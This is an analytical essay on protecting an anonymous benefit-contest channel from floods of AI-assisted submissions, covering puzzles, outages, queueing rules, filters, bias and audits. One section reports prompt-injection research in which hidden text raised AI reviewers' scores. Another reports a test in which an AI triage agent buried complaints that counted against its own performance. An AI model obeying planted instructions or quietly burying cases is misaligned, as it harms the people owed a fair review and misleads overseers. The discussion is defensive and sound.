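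Part of this argument is weaker for contests. An honest company may send thousands of emails a day, but Marta contests only one decision, so her phone could spend a minute solving a puzzle while she fills in the form. The ombudsman could also spare most honest people the puzzle by requiring it only when a request has no valid receipt. Gardner-Stephen proposed something similar for email in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, with puzzles only for messages that a filter flags as likely spam.

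However, Laurie and Clayton's argument is even stronger for the reviewers than it was for email, because an attacker needs so few messages. The table is based on the assumptions that each puzzle takes 30 seconds on one processor core and that a core costs 4 cents an hour. Lee and colleagues used Amazon prices that work out to about 5 cents an hour per core.

| Aim of the attack | Puzzles to solve | Core-hours | Cost | Review time needed |
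|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use up the agency's spare review capacity for a year | 2,000 | 17 | $0.67 | 3,000 hours |
| File 50,000 fabricated contests | 50,000 | 417 | $17 | 75,000 hours |
| Send a server 250 requests a second for a day | 21.6 million | 180,000 | $7,200 | None |

Puzzles therefore protect servers but not reviewers. A puzzle that takes 30 seconds of computing costs about 0.03 cents per contest. Each puzzle would have to take more than 41 hours on one core to match the price of credentials, which is $83,000 for 50,000 contests. An attacker with 1,000 hijacked computers could solve all 50,000 of the 30-second puzzles in 25 minutes and pay nothing for the electricity.

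### Contesting while the website is down

During an outage, Marta should still be able to contest the decision by post, by telephone or in person. People without a smartphone or an internet connection need these options all the time.

Someone contesting a decision could mail a paper form with a printed receipt and no name or return address. They would keep the part of the receipt that shows their mailbox code and use it to read the answer online later or ask for it at a counter. The postmark should determine whether they met the deadline, because they can't control how long delivery takes.

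During an outage, a person contesting a decision could call a telephone helpline. A receipt is too long to read out, so she would give the first ten digits of its serial number to fix the date of her challenge, then send the complete receipt within two weeks. If 40 people a day would normally contest, a three-day outage would produce about 120 calls, which would take ten hours at five minutes each. Attackers can also flood a telephone line with automated voices, but a call not followed by a valid receipt would lapse and never reach a reviewer. The helpline shouldn't store callers' telephone numbers.

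A clerk at a library or post office could scan the receipt and help with the form. This would be safer for Marta than the agency's office, where a caseworker might recognise her. Some people will try several routes during an outage, so if the same receipt arrives by post and online, the ombudsman should merge the two contests instead of rejecting one as a duplicate.

After an outage, the ombudsman should automatically extend every deadline that fell during it or in the next few days. People shouldn't have to apply for an extension, since Marta can't easily prove that she tried to connect, and a server has no record of a request that never reached it. Adding the same number of days to each deadline, perhaps ten after a four-day outage, keeps the deadlines spread out, whereas a single new date for everyone could bring another surge.

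The server also has to keep accepting the March key throughout the extension, or it would reject the receipts that the extension was meant to protect. People who have to answer a reviewer's question or an accusation of abuse need the extra days too.

An organisation independent of the agency should decide what counts as an outage. It could send a test contest every ten minutes, both directly and through Tor, and declare an outage for any hour in which at least two of the six tests on either route failed. It should send the tests from an old phone on a slow connection, because a fast office computer might get through even while the puzzles were shutting out people with cheaper devices.

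## Dividing scarce review time

Even if every contest carries a genuine receipt and nobody contests the same refusal twice, Marta's agency could receive 200,000 contests a year. Reviewing them all would take 300,000 hours, but its reviewers have only 18,000 hours, enough to review 6 per cent of the contests.

Limits per person also don't restrict how long each contest is, as Schmitz and colleagues point out. The limits may even make contests longer. Naito expects people who can submit only a few times to put more into each submission, because a language model lets them add pages with almost no effort.

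An agency has to decide whose challenge a reviewer reads first. If it avoids the decision, it still favours some people, probably those with more time or better help. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the British civic technology charity mySociety, recommends choosing the criteria deliberately and stating them clearly.

### Order of arrival, lotteries and urgency

Reviewing contests in order of arrival favours whoever files fastest, though it seems fair because it ignores who people are. An assistant that files a contest the minute a refusal arrives will always be ahead of Marta, who may need two weeks to get a payslip. Naito notes that such a queue favours mass submitters for the same reason.

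A lottery removes the advantage of filing quickly, but some people then wait a very long time. Suppose 2,250 contests arrive in one month and the usual 833 arrive each month after that, while the agency reviews 1,000 a month. If it draws each month's 1,000 from everyone still waiting, about one person in seven from the first month will still be waiting after three draws. If it reviewed contests in order of arrival, it would finish all 2,250 in two and a quarter months. The agency could combine the two rules by taking the weeks in order and drawing lots only among contests from the same week.

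A lottery should also decide only the order in which cases are reviewed. According to mySociety, the British Academy draws lots among applications that score above a cutoff, and applicants who lose get nothing. Marta has a right to a review, so losing the draw can delay her review but can't cancel it.

It makes sense to review urgent cases first, since someone facing eviction can't wait as long as someone disputing €12. But proof of urgency, such as an eviction notice, may identify the contester, and if ticking a box marked "urgent" gets a contest reviewed sooner, every drafting assistant will tick it. Naito would base priority only on the formal type of case, which nobody has to judge. For example, the agency could review refusals of rent support before refusals of a clothing grant. If it signed receipts with a separate key for each benefit, a receipt would prove the type of case without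 revealing anything else.

Some agencies may want an AI model to make finer distinctions. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three models compare pairs of homeless households and pairs of emergency department patients, then combined the answers into rankings. They recommend two checks before anyone relies on such a ranking.

One check looks for circles. If a model puts Marta before Ali, Ali before Rosa, and Rosa before Marta, no ranking can agree with all three answers. The coefficient of consistency is

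*ζ* = 1 − (circles found) ÷ (most circles possible)

Five contests allow at most five circles, so a model that produced one would score 0.8. The other check repeats the whole ranking and compares the results:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs)

Five contests form ten pairs. If two rankings put eight of those pairs in the same order, *τ* is 0.6. A month's 1,000 contests form 499,500 pairs, but a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate *ζ*.

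The Llama model did best on *ζ* and the Qwen model on *τ*, so an agency that ran only one check might choose a model that failed the other. Neither check detects a consistent bias, so a model that always put men before women could pass both.

### Forms, length limits and reserved hours

A structured form saves time for everyone. If it cut the average review from 90 minutes to 60, the same 12 reviewers could handle 18,000 contests instead of 12,000. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, favours this kind of redesign over new fees or identity checks. It also suggests paying some benefits automatically so that nobody has to apply for them.

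Length limits are quicker to introduce but less reliable. Naito describes how patent applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008. A language model can condense thirty pages into fifteen in seconds, and the denser text may take just as long to review.

A length limit can't always prevent overload, because many short submissions also take a long time to read. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes how supporters of a go-kart track in Sydney, with help from AI, sent the city council 3,682 submissions about the track's lease, when the previous record was 800. The submissions averaged only about 94 words each, but they totaled 345,000 words, which the track's operator said would take staff 45 days to read.

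The agency could also reserve hours for people who have no AI help, but it can't identify them from their writing. Naito cites research in which widely used detectors classified more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. If the agency relied on such a detector, it would turn away many of the people the hours were meant for.

Reserving some review hours for each route would be safer. Suppose 40,000 contests arrive in a year, 2,000 of them by post or from library counters. If the agency chose 12,000 at random, it would review about 600 of those 2,000. Reserving 3,000 hours would cover all 2,000, and everyone else's chance of a review that year would fall from 30 to 26 per cent. People with AI help could print their contests and post them, so the reserve would work best at counters where a clerk helps to fill in the form.

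TNO points out that governments have to treat citizens equally despite limited capacity. Reserving review time for some people treats citizens differently, but so does a queue where people with the fastest software get reviewed first.

The agency could combine these rules. It might set aside 3,000 hours for urgent types of case, 3,000 for contests made by post or at counters, and 1,000 for checking its own work. The remaining 11,000 hours would cover about 7,300 contests, taken week by week, in an order drawn by lot within each week. Any unused reserved hours would go to the general queue each month.

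### Naito's Flow-by-Flow

Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, is meant to keep the workload within the reviewers' capacity without anyone judging the content of submissions. It uses a score, a cap and a separate route for excess submissions.

The score estimates how much work a submission will cause from things that software can count. For a contest, these might be pages, attachments and legal rules cited. The software divides each count by the median for past contests to get *x*, and then computes

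*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × max(1, *x*₃)^*w*₃

The weights *w* would come from recorded review times. If every weight is 1 and the medians are two pages, four attachments and one rule, a contest with six pages, eight attachments and one rule scores 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. A contest with two pages and three attachments scores 1.

The "max" keeps a low number of attachments from offsetting a very long text. Without it, a contest with ten times the usual pages and a fifth of the usual attachments and rules would score 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is below average. Naito would also take the medians from a fixed period, ideally before AI writing became common. Otherwise, longer contests would raise the median, and the score would gradually stop flagging them.

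The cap limits the hours reviewers spend each week, which would be about 346 at Marta's agency. When the hours run out, the remaining contests wait until the next week. Reviewers never have to rush, even if the score is badly wrong, but the queue can grow without limit.

Submissions above a threshold score, or beyond a person's allowance, have to take the separate route. Naito sets four requirements for it:

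- Nobody judges the content.
- It takes no time from reviewers.
- People pay with the time of a verified person, not with money.
- Every additional submission has its own cost.

Naito's example of such a route is *identity-bound waiting*. The submitter shows an identity document at an office, waits, shows it again and receives a passcode for one submission. The wait equals a base time multiplied by the score and divided by the threshold. With a base of two hours and a threshold of 3, the contest that scored 6 would require a four-hour wait.

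This would deter someone who files large numbers of nearly worthless contests. The fabricator whose contests bring in €6 each on average would probably leave after half an hour. But it wouldn't deter people with a lot to gain. In Naito's example, deterring a submission worth 10,000 from someone whose time is worth 30 an hour and whose score is twice the threshold would require a base time of more than 166 hours.

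Naito offers the waiting only to show that one mechanism can meet all four requirements, and doesn't recommend it as it stands. The waiting would be hard on people with disabilities and people who live far from an office. For benefits, the score seems just as troubling. Someone with a long illness and three part-time employers needs more pages and attachments than someone with one payslip, and so would wait longer.

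### Three more years, under assumptions

Naito compared this design with only hiring reviewers in 100,000 simulated cases, each with different growth rates and other conditions. The workload typically exceeded capacity in the fifth year with hiring alone, and in the eighth when a limit on submissions and the score were added. The median gain was three years, and the design kept the workload within capacity for longer in 91 per cent of cases.

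Those figures depend on guesses, because no institution has tried the design. Naito assumed the score would at first remove between 50 and 95 per cent of the workload, and that this effect would fade over 5 to 50 years. If it fades within about six years, the design outlasts hiring alone in fewer than half the cases. Naito concedes that people might learn to get round the score within a year or two.

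The simulated institutions also start with only 10 to 50 per cent of their capacity in use, while Marta's agency already uses 83 per cent, so it can't count on three years. Even with the full design, half of the demand typically exceeded capacity by the tenth year, so institutions would still have to decide whose cases to review first.

The limit on submissions is the more reliable part, because it never does worse than hiring alone as long as it takes no money away from hiring. Marta's agency already has such a limit, since each receipt allows one contest. The score would be new, and it has the weakest support. The agency could test it with little effort by checking whether it predicts how long reviewers took on old contests.

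### Waiting without showing a name

The office that checks identities would know who had waited to submit something. Naito would keep only a pseudonymous link between the check and the submission, delete it once it is no longer needed for audits, and not share it with any other institution. But anyone who could match the pseudonyms to names would still have a list of people who contested decisions.

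If people wait in person, an anonymous token could replace the identity check. Marta would sit in a library for two hours, and a clerk would then sign one blinded number on her phone. The clerk wouldn't need her name, because Marta can't sit in two libraries at once. She would later send the signed number with her contest as a one-use token, and nobody could link it to her visit. This meets all four requirements except for the word "verified", though the clerk can see that she is a person.

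Waiting at home is harder to enforce. Marta's phone could send a nullifier for each two-hour period, so that nobody could use one credential for two waits at once. But a phone can wait while its owner sleeps, so an attacker with 1,000 bought credentials could complete 1,000 waits in two hours without anyone having to spend that time waiting.

People could also sell tokens from the library. Naito accepts paid waiting because every submission still takes hours of somebody's time. However, an anonymous token doesn't help a cleaner with two jobs who can't spare two hours.

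### What an automatic filter passes and drops

A filter could instead try to detect fabricated contests. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 genuine contests and an attacker with bought credentials adds 50,000 fabricated ones. The filter catches 95 per cent of the fabricated contests and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the genuine ones. That leaves 9,800 genuine and 2,500 fabricated contests, or 12,300 in all. Reviewing them takes 18,450 hours, 450 more than the agency has, and the filter has rejected 200 genuine contests.

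The table compares this filter with others. The last column assumes that reviewers work in random order through the contests that pass, until their 18,000 hours run out.

| Fabricated contests caught | Genuine contests rejected | Contests passed | Hours needed | Genuine contests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 200 (2%) | 19,800 | 29,700 | 5,940 |
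| 90% | 100 (1%) | 14,900 | 22,350 | 7,970 |
| 95% | 200 (2%) | 12,300 | 18,450 | 9,560 |
| 98% | 600 (6%) | 10,400 | 15,600 | 9,400 |

In an attack of this size, almost any filter is better than none. The strictest filter leaves reviewers with spare time, but it rejects so many genuine contests that fewer people get a review than with the 95 per cent filter.

The catch rate probably won't stay at 95 per cent, because an attacker who learns at once which contests failed can adjust the next batch. Each percentage point lost adds 500 contests and 750 hours of review. The channel could send rejections only once a month and give no details about the filter, but honest people would then also have to wait, and to guess why their contests were rejected.

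A filter that closes contests by itself is also hard to reconcile with a right to human intervention. The ombudsman should tell people through the mailbox that their contests were closed and let them continue under their own names. A clerk could then check each name against the list of refusals in a few minutes. Few people who had sold a credential would come forward. But the 200 honest people whom the filter wrongly rejected would have to give up their anonymity to continue.

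### Hidden instructions in submissions

If a filter or triage model reads free text, senders can include instructions to the model in that text. Researchers have tested this mostly on scientific papers, because some authors have hidden such instructions in manuscripts.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), hidden text asking for a positive review raised the average AI rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers, using text that looked harmless to a human but gave the model an instruction. Most of the weak papers rose to ratings that would normally mean acceptance with some models, but hardly any did with GPT-5.4.

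These differences matter to an agency because a supplier might replace the model behind a triage tool without much notice. The agency could reduce the risk by giving the model only the form's figures and fixed choices. If the model must process attachments, it could work from an image of each page, so that its input is limited to what a human can see. This wouldn't stop an instruction written in plain view, but a reviewer would notice the instruction later.

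The operator of a triage system could also manipulate it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent sorts 20 messages, 8 of them about billing complaints, after reading that such messages count against its performance. Archiving any one complaint is easy to defend, so a reviewer would have to look at the whole inbox to see that the agent was burying them. An agency could use a triage model in the same way to bury contests about one embarrassing fault, and no single file would reveal it.

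### Bias against uncertain or less fluent writers

Filters and triage models may also judge people by how they write. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 research papers in different styles without changing their content, and gave them to six AI reviewers. The reviewers preferred the confident version between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the hesitant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21 per cent of the papers only in the confident version, and 3 per cent only in the hesitant one. Versions in native and non-native style received nearly the same scores.

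*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) did find a penalty for non-native writing. The study used emails by learners of Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of them. All six models rated the learners as less competent and less likeable, although they were given no information about the writers. Human raters did the same, and their bias was mostly larger.

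The two results may not conflict, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues had a model write their non-native versions in correct, publishable English, whereas Orita and colleagues used what learners had written. A contest that someone types on a phone in a second language is closer to the learners' emails. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds that most models comparing answers in two languages prefer the English one, whether or not it is correct.

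Tone can also affect a model's judgment. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed patients' gender or made their descriptions more emotional or anxious, then asked doctors and five models what care each patient needed. In cases where most doctors' advice stayed the same, the models' accuracy fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, while the doctors' accuracy hardly changed. The models are now old, so current systems may do better. One of the five, GPT-4o, also wrote the altered descriptions, which may differ from what real patients write. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts a similar drop when legal AI is given text written by people without lawyers, but the figures it cites on typing errors date from 2023.

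A filter's low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate among people who write less fluently. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 genuine contesters write with little fluency, and the filter rejects 11 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. It then rejects 110 + 90 = 200 people, or 2 per cent overall.

Using only the form's fixed fields would remove most of these cues. Where people have to explain something, a model could turn each explanation into a plain list of facts in a standard format. The model might leave out a crucial fact, so the contester should see the list before it is submitted.

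### Similar contests

Similar contests, like the 800 that the charity filed, may mean that the software has made the same mistake many times.

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments in Germany and Japan have sometimes dismissed similar submissions to public consultations in bulk. RadicalxChange proposes a more careful approach for letters to members of Congress, in which software would count ten thousand letters saying the same thing as one view. That may suit opinions, but if 3,000 people lose a benefit because of the same error, each of them is owed money.

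mySociety recommends turning individual complaints into collective fixes, so that one person's complaint removes the need for others. It also reports that Britain's information regulator gives priority to complaints with a public benefit. The agency could likewise move a group of similar contests forward if one answer might settle them all.

The channel should group contests by the rule in dispute, the reason for refusal and the software version, rather than by wording. A language model can describe the same fault in thousands of ways, and unrelated cases can look alike when people use the same template.

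Suppose 3,000 contests dispute the same rule. Reviewing each would take 4,500 hours, a quarter of the year's capacity. A random sample of 100 takes 150 hours. If reviewers find that 60 of the 100 refusals were wrong, the 95 per cent interval for the whole group is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.6 ± 0.1

About 50 to 70 per cent of the 3,000 refusals were therefore wrong, affecting 1,500 to 2,100 people. Only 10 per cent of all the agency's refusals are wrong, so this is strong evidence of a shared fault. It justifies correcting the rule and reopening all 3,000 cases, along with those of people who received the same kind of refusal but never contested it.

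The sample doesn't show which of the other 2,900 people are right. The agency can't pay them all or pay each of them 60 per cent, but it can run their files through the corrected software and send only the doubtful ones to a reviewer.

If reviewers found only 5 wrong refusals in 100, the agency would have less reason to suspect the rule. But the group could still contain about 60 to 340 wrong refusals, so the agency would have to return the contests to the ordinary queue instead of rejecting them together.

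The sample has to be random, because the first 100 contests might all come from one charity that prepared its cases well. Reviewers should also record fabricated contests separately. If an attacker added 3,000 fabricated contests to this group, the share of wrong refusals would fall from 60 to 30 per cent, making a real fault look half as serious.

### Checks on the channel

The ombudsman can test the filter by planting contests whose correct outcome is known. These take up no review time if the software removes them before they reach a reviewer, so the ombudsman can plant thousands. Half could be written fluently and half clumsily, with the same facts. With 1,000 of each, the biased filter described above would reject about 10 fluent contests and 110 clumsy ones. Planted fabrications would show whether the filter's catch rate was falling.

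Planted contests can test the reviewers too. Two hundred a year would take 300 hours. Naito suggests comparing reviewers' error rates on busy and quiet days, then setting the cap below the workload at which errors start to rise. Reviewers should know that some contests are planted but not which ones, and the ombudsman should leave planted contests out of the published figures.

Checking a sample of rejected contests works well for rejections by reviewers, but much less well for rejections by the filter. In the example, only 200 of the 47,700 contests the filter rejects are genuine, so a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than one genuine contest on average. Even if the sample contained none, the true rate could still be 1.5 per cent, or more than 700 genuine contests. The ombudsman should therefore rely mainly on planted contests, and look most closely at the rejections where the filter's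 confidence was lowest. The share of people who win after continuing under their own names is also useful, although it misses everyone who gave up.

The ombudsman can compare totals to detect whether the triage model consistently ranks one type of contest too low, which no single file would reveal. If contests about double-counted wages make up 10 per cent of all contests but 40 per cent of those the model ranks last, somebody should find out why.

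*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a file on every AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would check whether an agency had audited its system properly. Because one audit can cover many decisions, the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. A contest channel could keep such a file on its filter and repeat the planted tests whenever the model changed.

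Average waiting times can mislead in the same way as average error rates. If 90 per cent of contests come through the app and take 50 days, and 10 per cent come by post and take 150, the average is 60 days, which hides the much longer wait for postal contests. The ombudsman should publish waiting times by route, language and type of benefit, including how long the slowest tenth of contests took.

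An anonymous channel can't report waiting times by age, disability or nationality unless people volunteer the information. The mailbox could display these questions after the decision, when the answers can no longer affect the case, and store the answers without the contest number. Some people won't answer, and those who waited longest may have stopped checking the mailbox. The ombudsman shouldn't publish figures for very small groups, because a caseworker who saw a waiting time for the only Finnish-language contest in March would know whose it was.
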